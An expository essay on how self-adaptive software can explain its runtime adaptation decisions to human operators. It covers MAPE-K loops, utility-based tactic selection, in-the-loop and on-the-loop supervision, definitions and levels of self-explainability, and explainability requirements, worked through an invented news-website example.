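# Explaining Runtime Adaptation Decisions to the Operators of Self-Adaptive Software

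## Self-adaptive software and the operator who supervises it

Self-adaptive software monitors itself and its surroundings while it runs, and changes its own configuration or behaviour to keep meeting its goals. Examples include a cloud service that rents extra servers when traffic climbs and a drone that breaks off its mission when its battery runs low. An adaptation decision is the choice to make one of the available changes, or none, at a given moment. The operator, who supervises the running system, has to judge whether these decisions make sense, which is hard without knowing the reasons for them. Researchers, mostly in software engineering, have therefore built methods that explain adaptation decisions to operators.

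The best-known proposal to hand system administration over to software came from IBM, which published a manifesto in October 2001 warning of a software complexity crisis. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) described systems that would manage themselves once administrators had set high-level objectives. They expected software to take over in stages, first collecting information for administrators, then suggesting courses of action, and later making the lower-level decisions itself as people came to trust it.

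### Two parts and a loop

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) defines a self-adaptive system by two principles. The external principle is that the system achieves its goals under changing and uncertain conditions with little or no human intervention. The internal principle is that it consists of a managed system, which does the work users want done, and a managing system, which is a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and its environment and changes the managed system when conditions require it.

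Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that relay their readings by radio to a central gateway. The sensors are the managed system. The managing system is software at the gateway that sets the sensors' radio power to minimum, medium or maximum. Higher power loses fewer packets but drains the batteries faster. When demand is 5 packets per second and there is little interference, minimum power is enough and the network lasts 5 to 8 years. If demand rises to 20 packets per second, either medium or maximum power is enough. The managing system picks medium because the network then lasts 3 to 5 years instead of 1 to 3. An operator who saw only the new setting would not learn that maximum power was also an option.

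Most descriptions of the managing system follow one reference design, the MAPE-K loop. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge. Kephart and Chess drew the structure in 2003, and *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still uses it to sort the recent literature. The drone in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) shows the steps:

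- **Monitor.** The loop observes the drone's state and behaviour, and its environment.
- **Analyse.** It detects that energy is running low and decides that the drone must change what it is doing, or risk a crash.
- **Plan.** It works out the change: abandon the mission and make a safe landing.
- **Execute.** It carries out the actions in the plan.

The knowledge in the middle is a repository that all four functions share. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) says it typically holds runtime models, which are machine-readable descriptions of the system, its goals or its state that the software keeps up to date. The same essay notes that real systems need not have one component per letter, and that a single decision-making component may handle both analysis and planning. The layout matters for explaining a decision because the analysis contains the reason for acting at all, the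 planning contains the reason for choosing this action over another, and both depend on goals stored in the knowledge.

Some loops are simple enough to need little explaining. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, asked practitioners how their systems analyse conditions. Of the 73 mechanisms reported, 16 were comparisons with a threshold. If the rule is "add a machine when the queue is not empty", stating the rule is enough to explain the decision. Decisions are harder to explain when a loop weighs several concerns against each other.

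### Tactics, quality attributes and utility

A tactic is a ready-made adaptation action with known effects, cost and delay. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) describes two tactics for industrial software that collects data from devices at wind and solar power plants. When too many devices join the network, the system can automatically switch on another processing computer, which in the paper's model adds capacity for 80 data requests per second at a dollar an hour. It can also ask a person to install one. This adds capacity for 150 requests per second at the same hourly cost, because the person can also redistribute devices among the machines already running, but it takes much longer.

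Requests per second and dollars per hour are quality attributes, measurable concerns that the system trades against one another. To compare tactics, the managing system has to put these concerns on one scale, usually utility, a number for how well a configuration serves the goals taken together. Cámara and colleagues convert performance and cost each into a utility value, then weight these values by their importance to the business, for example 0.8 for performance and 0.2 for cost.

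Somebody has to choose those weights. Kephart and Chess warned early on that even a goal as plain as "maximize utility" requires a person to write a complicated function of many attributes, and that mistakes in it are hard to trace because they affect the system's behaviour only indirectly.

### One decision on a news website

Take an invented news website, with invented numbers, under heavy load. It resembles Znn.com, a simulated news service on which researchers test adaptation methods. As *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (2021) describes it, Znn.com can enlist or discharge servers and raise or reduce the quality of its content, with response time, content quality, server utilisation and budget as its objectives. The invented site is simpler. It has two tactics to choose from: add servers, or stop sending images to half of its users. Its managing system gives each option a cost score,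 which is utility turned upside down, so that the lower score wins:

score = seconds of response time + 0.5 × dollars per hour + 2 × share of users without images

| | Add servers | Drop images for half the users |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| Running cost | $4 an hour | $2 an hour |
| Share of users without images | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.8 + 2.0 + 0 = 2.8 | 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.6 |

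The site drops the images. The arithmetic is correct, but the operator may still be baffled. The screen shows that half the readers have lost their pictures, pages load in 0.6 seconds and the bill is $2 an hour. The loop reports only the winning option, so the operator can't see that the alternative was adding servers, that it lost by only 0.2, or which weights produced the result.

The site dropped the images mainly to save money. The two dollars saved contribute 1.0 to the comparison, while speed contributes 0.2. Without money in the score, adding servers would win easily, by 0.8 to 1.6. An operator might plausibly guess that the site gave up images for speed, and would then look for the fault in the wrong place.

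The weight on images, *w*, deserves the most attention. Adding servers scores 2.8 whatever *w* is, because nobody loses images, and dropping images scores 1.6 + 0.5*w*. The two scores are equal when *w* is 2.4, and above that value the choice reverses. A weight of 2 treats the loss of images for the whole readership as no worse than spending another $4 an hour. The two options would tie at $4.80. Many editors would put the figure far higher, and an operator who could see the weight would know at once what to dispute. A contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen option with an alternative, could answer the question "why not add servers?", but it would have to show the rejected option and the weights.

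### Decisions that look ahead

The example so far involves a single choice with certain results, but real tactics take time and traffic is unpredictable. *Improving the Decision-Making Process of Self-Adaptive Systems by Accounting for Tactic Volatility* (2020) considers a web system that can either add a server, which is slow, or cut optional content, which is fast. Such a system may start adding a server before response times reach their limit because it predicts that they will. If they are likely to reach it before the server is ready, the system may cut content in the meantime. To an operator looking at the site's current state, adding the server looks like an unnecessary expense.

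A common way to model such sequences of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a cost or reward for each step. In the basic model, those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the news website, a state could record the level of traffic, the number of servers running and whether images are on. The actions would be the tactics. The probabilities would include the chance that heavy traffic stays heavy for the next ten minutes, and the score above could serve as the cost of each step.

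A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the planner looks for a policy with the lowest expected total cost. (Kephart and Chess use "policy" more loosely, for the goals and constraints that people give a system.) Planning this way hides more from the operator, because the reason for an action may now lie in states that the system has not reached and may never reach.

### In the loop and on the loop

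The operator's role differs from that of the developer, who built the managing system and can read its code, and from that of the end user, who notices only that the pictures have gone. In a small company one person may be both operator and developer, but an operator in the middle of a traffic spike does not have the afternoon that a developer can spend investigating a fault.

An operator in the loop takes part in making a decision or carrying it out, while an operator on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Cámara and colleagues list three ways an operator in the loop can take part: as a sensor, reporting what the software cannot easily detect; as a decision-maker; or as an effector, performing an action by hand. On the news website, an operator in the loop might be asked to approve the removal of images, and the site would stay slow until they answered. With an operator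 on the loop, the system would remove the images immediately and the operator could restore them.

Either arrangement depends on the operator's state. Cámara and colleagues model this with three factors: opportunity, meaning whether the operator is on site and free; willingness, which falls with stress; and capability, which rises with training. In their illustrative formula, a fully trained operator at half the maximum stress level has a one-half probability of completing the task. That figure is an unmeasured modelling assumption, but the underlying point is sound. Camara, Garlan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*, add that attention and ability vary within one person as well as between people, and conclude that the system should decide case by case whether to involve the operator.

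Practitioners still rely on human supervision. The industry survey by Weyns and colleagues drew 184 valid responses, 100 of them from people who had worked with self-adaptive systems. Of those 100, only 19 described their systems as fully automated, while 31 reported semi-automation and 47 a mixture. Asked how they made sure they could trust their systems, respondents named extensive testing 58 times, runtime monitoring and alerting 27 times, and human supervision 22 times. They mentioned formal verification, which researchers favour, three times.

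Practitioners wanted someone to oversee the system and act when something unexpected happened. One described runs of automatic actions, each acceptable by itself, that together caused outages worse than the original fault. Another complained that as the system grew more complex, fewer people understood all of its behaviour. Some companies saw supervision as temporary and planned to relax it as confidence grew. The sample came mainly from the researchers' own industrial contacts, so the proportions may not hold for industry at large, and the survey did not measure how well the supervisors did their job.

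It is also a little unclear which arrangement practitioners prefer. One survey respondent wrote that "humans want to stay in the loop". Yet *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022), which draws on an earlier batch of responses to the same survey, reports a need for people on the loop, since a person who takes part in every adaptation becomes a bottleneck. Respondents may not have used the two phrases as researchers do. *Explanation for Human-on-the-loop* offers further support for having people on the loop, arguing that an operator can bring expertise the system lacks and detect problems it has no record of. It also notes that explanations take time and that the operator may judge badly.

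### Two ways to be wrong

An operator on the loop can err by letting a bad adaptation decision stand or by stopping a good one. Suppose the images on the news website are evacuation maps during a flood. The score has no term for what the images show, so the site drops them, and an operator who fails to restore them lets a bad decision stand. On an ordinary evening of football results, an operator who mistakes the missing pictures for a malfunction and orders more servers stops a good decision, which costs $2 an hour and slows each page by 0.2 seconds.

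The flood also shows that decisions have to be judged by a standard outside the managing system, namely what the site's owners would want if they knew the circumstances. If a bad decision were just one with a worse score, a planner that calculates correctly would never make one, and the operator would have only bugs to catch.

The catch rate is the share of bad adaptation decisions that the operator stops or corrects, and the false-veto rate is the share of good ones that the operator stops. Both rates are needed to judge an operator, because an operator who reverses every decision has a perfect catch rate and one who never intervenes has a false-veto rate of zero. Oversight is the ability to tell good decisions from bad ones in time and to act on the difference, so it requires a high catch rate and a low false-veto rate.

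How often bad decisions occur also matters. Suppose the website makes 100 adaptation decisions in a month, 10 of them bad, and the operator stops 8 of the bad ones and 9 of the 90 good ones. The catch rate is 80% and the false-veto rate is only 10%, but 9 of the 17 interventions are mistakes.

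## What counts as an explanation of an adaptation decision

An operator who makes nine mistaken interventions out of seventeen could use better explanations. But researchers use the word "explanation" for things as different as charts, logs, diagrams and sentences, and some of these would not help the operator understand the missing pictures. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews the research on systems that explain themselves and proposes definitions that help to sort these uses of the word.

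They separate explanations of a model, which can be a whole self-adaptive system, from explanations of behaviour. An explanation of a model is general and covers what the model can do and what its limits are. For the news website, it would include the two tactics and the fact that the score ignores what the images show. An operator who knew about that limit would have a reason to look at the site during a flood.

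An explanation of behaviour concerns one particular action. It needs the important features that led to the action, at least one reason for it, and the steps the system took. Beyer and colleagues shorten this to grounds, cause and effects, and require all three, so "because of B, C and D" qualifies only if it also states that A happened. In the website example, the grounds are heavy traffic and the price of servers, the cause is that dropping images scored better, and the effect is that half the users lost their images.

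Self-explainability is the ability to produce explanations of behaviour at runtime. Either the managing system or a separate component on top of it can do this. Beyer and colleagues use "at runtime" broadly, to include real-time explanations, which accompany the action; post-action explanations, which come slightly later but still serve their purpose; and forensic explanations, which examine complicated failures after the fact. On the website, a notice could appear as the images vanish or a few minutes afterwards, or an analysis the next morning could trace how a run of automatic actions ended in an outage. The morning analysis comes too late for the operator to stop anything, so it can only improve oversight of later decisions.

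### How many systems qualify

The review's search, as of April 2025, returned 507 records. Screening by title, abstract and keywords narrowed these to 154, and reading the full texts left 105 studies. Only 56 of the 105 defined explainability, even implicitly, and 24 described something that met the review's definition of self-explainability. Beyer and colleagues were generous in counting these 24, allowing some latitude for mostly conceptual work.

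They also propose six levels of self-explainability, each of which includes the abilities of the levels below it:

- **Level 0.** The system provides no explanation in the sense of the definition.
- **Level 1.** An explanation of behaviour exists, and people can get at it at runtime.
- **Level 2.** The system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted.
- **Level 3.** It can tailor explanations to different recipients, such as end users, developers or other systems.
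- **Level 4.** Its explanations adapt to specific needs, or it can elaborate on them when someone asks.
- **Level 5.** It can explain all its behaviour, whether past, present, future or hypothetical, to everyone relevant.

The review rates five of the 24 at level 2, the highest level that anything built so far has reached, and eight at level 1. The other eleven are concepts, which it rates by what they are meant to do.

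The levels don't fit the definition well. Beyer and colleagues describe a level 1 system, which explains itself only on request, as at best ready to become self-explainable, yet eight of the 24 systems are at that level. Operators might also rank the levels differently. During a traffic spike, an operator may prefer a level 1 system that answers when asked to a level 2 system that interrupts.

The count could also easily miss methods that explain adaptation decisions under another name, because the search required every record to contain a word such as "self-explainable" or "self-diagnosis".

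### Four candidates on the news website

Suppose the website has just dropped its images and the operator wants to know why. A log line such as `action=drop_images share=0.5 score=2.6` is not an explanation, because it gives the effect and a score but neither the grounds for the decision nor its cause. Beyer and colleagues excluded every study in their logging group because they held that a passive record may help people interpret a system but does not explain anything to them.

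A feature-importance chart, which ranks inputs by their influence on a result, does no better. Two popular tools for producing these rankings are LIME and SHAP. LIME changes the inputs slightly and fits a simple model to how the output changes. SHAP credits each input with the average difference it makes when added to every possible combination of the others. The website's score is a plain sum, so with the rejected option as the baseline, SHAP's credit for each term is the difference between the two options on that term: 1.0 for running cost, 1.0 for images and 0.2 for response time.

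Cost and images tie for first place when ranked by size. The ranking doesn't show that the saving favoured dropping the images while the loss of pictures counted against it. The chart also omits what the site did and which goal the action served. Beyer and colleagues excluded every method based on LIME or SHAP.

A decision tree comes closer to qualifying. The site's designers might approximate its behaviour with a few branches, such as dropping the images if traffic is heavy and more servers would cost too much. A patient operator could follow the branches and find the reason. Beyer and colleagues call such a tree interpretable, but they also require a component that does the explaining. The tree therefore qualifies only if it comes with software that finds the branch for tonight's traffic and puts it into words.

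*Explain Yourself* (2018) describes such a component for remote autonomous vehicles. An expert watched mission videos and explained the vehicle's actions aloud, and the researchers built a decision tree from this commentary. When a user asks why the vehicle surfaced, the software checks the tree against the mission's status and history, finds the possible reasons and their probabilities, and fills in sentence templates. But the tree came from the expert's account, and the vehicle's own software may have worked differently. The sentences can therefore have the right form but misstate what produced the decision, and the definition doesn't test for this.

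The last candidate is "Traffic is heavy, so to keep pages fast at low cost the site removed images for half its users; adding servers would have cost $2 an hour more." This counts as an explanation because it gives the trigger, the goal and the rejected option as well as the action. If a developer wrote it the next day, it would still explain the behaviour, but it would not make the site self-explainable.

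The definition does not require an explanation to mention the rejected option. "Traffic is heavy, so the site removed images to keep pages fast" also meets the definition, although it would confirm the operator's mistaken guess that the site gave up images mainly for speed. An explanation can therefore meet the definition without giving an operator enough information to decide whether to intervene.

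### Whether experts need so much

The standard may be too high in another respect. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports on a seminar whose participants defined an explanation as something that makes a typical member of its audience understand. They imagined a car's navigation system that leaves the motorway and rejoins it at the next junction because a traffic message has reported an accident. They argued that the message log is a perfect explanation for an engineer but useless to most drivers.

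An experienced operator has more in common with the engineer. Spelling everything out can even do harm. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that explaining something to people who already understand it may make them wrongly think they don't. But stating the obvious sometimes helps. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) cites a study of semi-autonomous driving in which drivers preferred a reason ("obstacle ahead") to a description ("the car is braking"), but drove most safely when they got both.

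Whether a log can explain a decision to an expert depends on what the log contains. The line above omits the alternative, and no amount of expertise can recover it. A fuller entry could read:

`drop_images: time 0.6, cost 1.0, images 1.0, total 2.6; add_servers: time 0.8, cost 2.0, images 0, total 2.8`

An operator who knows the scoring formula can work out from the log entry why adding servers scored lower than the chosen option and how close the decision was. Refusing to count the entry as an explanation would be too strict, because it contains the same reasons as a good sentence would, though fewer people can understand it.

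The case against importance rankings is better. Beyer and colleagues object that when a heatmap marks the pixels behind a medical diagnosis, a professional still has to supply the causal link between the two. An operator can work out the link by arithmetic from the fuller log entry, but even an expert has to guess it from a ranking that omits direction, action and alternative.

If explanations are defined by their result, nobody can tell whether a log entry qualifies until operators have tried to use it. The review's definition can be applied just by inspecting the entry. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* is closer to the review's position and treats logs, like code and decision-making modules, as something that needs explaining. For operators, a sensible compromise is to accept a log entry as an explanation if it contains the reasons and operators have shown they can read it correctly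 under time pressure.

### Five questions an operator can ask

An explanation must also contain different information depending on whether the operator asks about the action itself, the timing of the action, an alternative, what will happen next, or the consequences of stepping in.

| Question | What the answer needs |
|---|---|
| Why this? | The conditions at the time of the decision, and the goal that the action served |
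| Why not that? | The predicted effects of the alternative and the weights in the comparison, or the constraint that ruled it out |
| Why now? | What changed since the last decision, any forecast behind the action, and the tactic's delay |
| What next? | The policy, and the likely course of traffic |
| What if I override? | A prediction of what follows from the operator's action, including how the loop will react |

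Even "why this?" has two meanings, "how come?" and "what for?", a distinction that *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For the website, the answer to "how come?" is heavy traffic, and the answer to "what for?" is fast pages at low cost. The goal alone is a poor answer. *Explainable Planning* (2017) points out that "because it got me closer to the goal" does not explain why a planner chose an action, and the same could be said of a decision to add servers.

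People often seem to ask "why not that?" In a study reported in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), 151 of the 168 questions users asked about plans were contrastive why-questions about specific decisions. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argues that retelling the planning algorithm's steps does not answer such a question. The answer should show that the plan is better than the user's alternative, or at least no worse. That requires agreement on what "better" means, so the answer has to include the weights used to compare the plans. Sometimes the alternative was never available, perhaps because it exceeded the budget, and then the operator needs an explanation of the constraint instead of a comparison.

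In the same study, users asked less often about the timing or order of actions than about whether they happened at all. Those users were questioning finished plans, whereas an operator watching a live system may care more about timing, especially when a slow tactic starts early because of a forecast. In that case, the forecast explains why the tactic started when it did.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) ranks why-questions as the most demanding, because answering them means mentally undoing events and working out what would have happened instead. For a planner that scores its alternatives, the order of difficulty may be reversed. The website has already calculated what adding servers would have done, so it can answer "why not add servers?" from a record, if it kept one. Many overrides have no such record. If the operator wants to restore the images without adding servers,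 for example, the site would have to run its model again because it never scored that option.

An operator should know before intervening what the loop could do afterwards, so the answer has to cover that too. If the operator restores the images and nothing else changes, dropping them may still score best at the next cycle, and the site could drop them again.

Hypothetical questions can take a long time to answer. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, built EARL, a library for systems that learn a policy by trial and reward. It searches for situations in which the system would have decided differently. They tested it on a simulated bike-sharing network in which software moves bikes between five stations, after modifying the simulation so that it could restart from any chosen state. Methods that explored the simulation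 took on average between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation. A method that used stored data produced an explanation in under a millisecond after about 16 hours of training, but 18% of its situations broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. EARL finds circumstances that would change a decision. Predicting what an override would do is a different task, but it also needs a model that software can run from the current state.

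### Explanations that the software uses itself

The recipient of an explanation can be a person or a system. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* gives the example of two autonomous cars from different manufacturers that have to cooperate. A managing system can also use explanations of its own predictive models to plan faster, with no operator involved.

*Explanation-driven Self-adaptation using Model-agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* introduced this approach under the name XDA. Negri, Nicolosi and colleagues presented its successor, XDA-II, in *Efficient Self-Adaptation through Explanation-Driven White-Box Optimization* (2026). One of their test systems is a rescue robot that can change settings such as its speed and camera quality. For each requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from people, a trained classifier predicts whether the robot will meet it under given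 settings and conditions. The classifiers are black boxes, so a planner would normally have to try many settings to find good ones.

XDA-II prepares partial dependence plots and an importance ranking before the robot starts work. Each plot shows how the predicted chance of meeting a requirement changes with one setting, averaged over the other features. For example, the robot's predicted chance of meeting its requirement on misclassifying obstacles falls sharply above 4 metres per second. The ranking shows which settings matter most for each requirement. The planner uses the ranking to choose which setting to change, and the plots to decide in which direction and how far.

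When the classifiers predict a violation, the planner looks up known situations similar to the current one (ten in the experiments). Starting from each, it finds the requirement least likely to be met, moves the most influential setting to the value that best suits all the requirements together, and repeats this with the remaining settings. It then moves the settings back towards ideal values engineers chose, as long as the predicted chance of meeting each requirement stays high enough. Without this last step, the robot could keep its distance from people by standing still.

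Negri and colleagues tested XDA-II on six simulated systems, with 200 starting conditions for each. Its median planning time stayed below one second on all six. The original XDA needed up to 10 seconds, and two methods that searched the black boxes directly took more than 100 seconds on the harder systems. XDA-II's adaptations succeeded about as often as those of the black-box methods.

These results concern the planner. Negri and colleagues say they want decisions that take less computation, and they regard better human understanding as a side effect. Their aids include the rankings that Beyer and colleagues refuse to call explanations. The planner can use these rankings because it already has the goals and the current conditions, which an operator would have to find elsewhere. Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra (2022) instead demonstrated an automated process that explains a robot's successful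 and unsuccessful adaptations in terms that people can understand. Camilli and Mirandola later worked on XDA-II.

XDA-II could probably serve operators too, with some additions. While planning, it identifies the requirement most at risk, the setting that matters most to that requirement, and the setting's new value. Another component could turn these into a sentence such as "The robot was likely to come too close to people, so it slowed from 4 to 2 metres per second." That would meet the review's definition. The component could also name a rejected option, because the planner produces several before one is chosen.

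## Explainability as a requirement on the system

A component that explains adaptations in words costs money, so developers will probably build one only if somebody asks for it. Software engineers record such requests as requirements. A functional requirement states what the system must do, such as adding a server when pages load slowly. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) adopts a definition of a non-functional requirement as an attribute of the system or a constraint on it. Examples include response time, security and usability, and many researchers now include explainability.

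A requirement is of little use unless someone can check whether the finished system meets it. A tester can check "95% of pages shall load within one second" by loading pages and counting how many meet the limit. "The system shall be explainable" is harder to check because it provides no criterion for deciding who is right if a developer hands over the source code and claims to have met it, but an operator looking at missing pictures disagrees. Usability has the same problem. Chazette and colleagues note that some developers take it to mean long-term efficiency and others simplicity of use.

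Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatic generation of explainability requirements and software explanations from user reviews* that existing methods can find explanation-related concerns in reviews, but that turning those concerns into structured requirements remains difficult.

### The definition of Köhl and colleagues

In January 2019, researchers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery, met at Schloss Dagstuhl and found that they were using "explainability" in different ways. Greenyer and colleagues report that one working group tried to agree on a meaning and concluded that a system is explainable only in certain respects and to certain groups. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) sets out the group's definition at greater length, and *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum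 and colleagues, 2019) then develops it for requirements engineers.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) restate the later version in *In Terms of Explainability*. In slightly plainer words:

- *E* is an explanation of *X* with respect to aspect *Y* if processing *E* in context *C* makes any representative of target group *G* understand *X* with respect to *Y*.
- A system is explainable, for that group and in that context, if some means *M* can produce such an *E*.

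Whoever writes a requirement has to replace each letter with something specific.

*X*, the explanandum, is whatever someone fails to understand, such as the news website's decision to drop its images. *Y* is the specific aspect of *X* that needs explaining. An operator may know how the site removes images from its pages but not why it did so instead of adding servers. Leue and colleagues merge *X* and *Y*, since an explanandum can be an aspect of a system, but keeping *Y* separate is a useful reminder to be specific.

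*G* is the audience. Any large group includes somebody who lacks the usual skills, like a driver who can't read a map, so Bohlender and Köhl refer to representative members, who have the knowledge and abilities typical of the group. An explanation for operators therefore doesn't fail because one newcomer is confused by it, or succeed because a developer understands it easily.

*C* is the context, including how much time people have. Bohlender and Köhl had suggested adding it because a complicated matter may be explainable when people have plenty of time but not when they are under time pressure. Leue and colleagues point out that an event and its explanation can have different contexts. In their example, a man gives up on a smart coffee machine after several failed orders and later learns from his phone that it was being cleaned. Similarly, an operator who starts work at eight may need an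 explanation of something the site did at three in the morning.

The definition allows *M* to be the system itself, another system or a human expert, but *M* must actually be able to produce the explanation.

Understanding is the hardest part of the requirement to check. Bohlender and Köhl do not count the mere feeling of having understood. They suggest looking at effects, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading an explanation of it. But they warn that an engineer who is given the fix could repair the bug without understanding it.

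Leue and colleagues require only that an explanation contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. This describes conversations well, but it works poorly as a requirement, since almost any relevant sentence would meet it.

They are stricter about truth and want the information to be provably correct. They argue that this is achievable for software because it is built from models, although they concede that models of its surroundings can't be completely correct. This limit matters for adaptation decisions, many of which rest on forecasts that nobody can prove, such as that traffic will double by nine o'clock. It is better to require faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reports what actually produced the decision, including a forecast that later turned out wrong.

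### A requirement for the news website

With every letter replaced, a requirement for the invented news website could read as follows. The numbers are invented too.

> When the site drops images or adds servers in heavy traffic, the monitoring screen shall show within five seconds why the site chose that action over the other. Every figure shown shall match the record of the decision. After viewing the screen for one minute, at least 18 of 20 trained operators who did not build the site shall correctly predict what the site would have done under each of five changed conditions.

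One of the five questions could be what the site would have done if the extra servers had added $1 an hour to the bill instead of $2. Adding servers would then have made the running cost $3 and the score 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. That is better than the 2.6 for dropping images, so the site would have kept its images. Operators who think it dropped them for speed will get this wrong, because dropping them would still have been faster.

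The number of questions matters because the site has only two tactics, so an operator who guesses has an even chance of getting one question right but only a 3% chance of getting all five. The number of operators matters too, because even if 18 out of 20 pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A company with three operators would have to recruit testers elsewhere or accept weaker evidence.

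Leaving out any part of the requirement would let something useless through:

| Part left out | What would pass |
|---|---|
| Means: the monitoring screen | A developer who can work out the reason if someone phones |
| Explanandum: dropping images or adding servers | A system that explains only its nightly restarts |
| Aspect: why this action and not the other | A description of how the site removes pictures from a page |
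| Audience: operators who did not build the site | A log entry that only its developers can read |
| Context: heavy traffic, five seconds, one minute | A ten-page analysis the next morning |
| Understanding: correct predictions | Any message at all, including one that operators like but misread |
| Faithfulness: figures that match the record | An invented story that happens to produce the right predictions |

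The explainability requirement covers only the operator's understanding of the system. During the flood, an operator could predict the site's behaviour perfectly and still not notice that the missing images were evacuation maps, so oversight needs separate measures.

### Effects on other qualities

Explainability can help or harm the other qualities that a system needs. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) catalogued 57 qualities that explainability may affect. They took the effects from 229 papers and discussed them with seven requirements engineers.

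The literature reported that explanations can both improve and harm performance, while the engineers expected only harm. Explanations can help developers improve a system, but the catalogue lists real-time capability and efficiency among the qualities they reduce. The size of the reduction depends on the question being answered, since looking up a recorded option is far quicker than searching a simulation. A slow explanation delays the action only if the operator has to approve the action first.

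The same split between the literature and engineers appears in security. Explanations can help people understand a system's actual protections and behave accordingly, but they can also reveal how to attack or game it. A competitor who learned exactly when the news website drops its images could send just enough traffic to make it drop them. Restricting the explanation to operators reduces this risk, which is another reason to specify the audience in the requirement.

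According to both the papers and the engineers, explanations can improve usability, or harm it by overwhelming people with information and cluttering the screen. They take time to read, but can shorten the time needed to reach a judgement. The engineers also saw a danger to safety, and Chazette and colleagues give the example of explanations that distract people in critical situations.

The most worrying effect of explanations for oversight is on how well users decide. Explanations can make users' decisions more accurate, but they can also lead users to agree with a system's incorrect suggestions. Operators who did so would catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

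The catalogue also lists higher development cost and greater complexity for developers. Explanations can make maintenance easier, because they reveal the system's logic, or harder, because the components that produce them need maintaining too.

The catalogue gives the direction of each effect but not its size. The workshop with the requirements engineers included only one practitioner, and the literature review was not limited to self-adaptive systems. The catalogue works best as a checklist of what to measure on a particular system.

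### MAB-EX: a loop for producing explanations

A different working group at the Dagstuhl seminar considered how to build a system that explains itself, and published the result in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019). The group's framework, MAB-EX, uses the monitoring and analysis steps of the MAPE loop, but replaces planning and executing an adaptation with building and delivering an explanation.

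**Monitor.** The software records sensor data and the controller's commands, much as a MAPE-K loop does. It may also record earlier explanations and the recipient's questions and facial expressions, to judge whether an explanation satisfied the recipient. On the news website, it would record traffic, the chosen tactic and, ideally, the scores of both options.

In the **Analyse** phase, the software checks whether anything needs explaining. Someone may have asked a question, the system may have departed from its earlier behaviour, or the controller may have issued contradictory commands that achieve nothing. Looking for departures can miss behaviour that needs explaining. If the website drops its images every busy evening, dropping them during a flood looks normal, and the operator gets no explanation without asking for one.

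In the build step, the software extracts the likely causes from an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions. The result is still in an intermediate format. For the website, it might list the heavy traffic, the rejected option, and the differences in cost, images and response time.

In the **Explain** step, the software uses a recipient model to turn the intermediate result into an explanation that suits the recipient. The model describes what the recipient needs, such as text or speech and more or less detail. An operator might get one sentence, while an engineer might get a table of scores.

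The process ends there unless the software monitors how the recipient reacts or the recipient asks for more, in which case it becomes a loop. Compared with MAPE-K, MAB-EX adds the recipient to what the software monitors, and the explanation and recipient models to the knowledge it keeps.

A learning component can update both models, but the update may come too late for the operator. Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather. If the explanation model doesn't contain that behaviour, the system can't explain it until machine learning or a human expert has filled the gap. Explanations are therefore most likely to be missing when something unusual happens, which is when an operator may need them most.

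MAB-EX can be added to any computing system, adaptive or not, or built into an existing MAPE loop. Building it in seems better for explaining adaptation decisions, because the planner already has the options it rejected. A separate observer with access only to the actions would have to infer those options.

### What developers must prepare

Before the system runs, developers have to supply an initial explanation model, a recipient model and rules for recognising when an explanation is needed. Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two kinds of explanation model for a driver-assistance system at a narrow stretch of road. In their example, a driver has to stop because a car is oncoming and an emergency vehicle has registered to pass, although the roadworks are in the opposite lane and the road looks clear.

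One kind is a tree with "vehicle stops" at the root and possible reasons on the branches, like the tree researchers built from an expert's commentary on remote vehicles. Developers can build the tree at any time without changing the system, but they have to think of every event and reason in advance. As with the earlier tree, the reasons it gives may not be the ones the controller acted on.

The other kind uses scenarios, short executable rules about which messages the cars and the controller must, may or must not send. Developers attach a note to each message that a rule requests, giving the reason for it. For example, one rule refuses entry when a priority vehicle has registered, and its note gives that as the reason. At runtime the software collects the notes from the rules that applied. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the software searches past states for the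 event that made the condition true and finds that an emergency vehicle had signed in.

The scenarios can also serve as the controller's final code. The explanation then comes from the same rules as the behaviour, so it is more likely to be faithful, though developers could still write a misleading note. The software could also run the scenarios forward to estimate when the driver may pass. But Blumreiter and colleagues left open how to explain why an event did *not* happen, which is what an operator who asks "why not add servers?" needs to know.

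### How much exists

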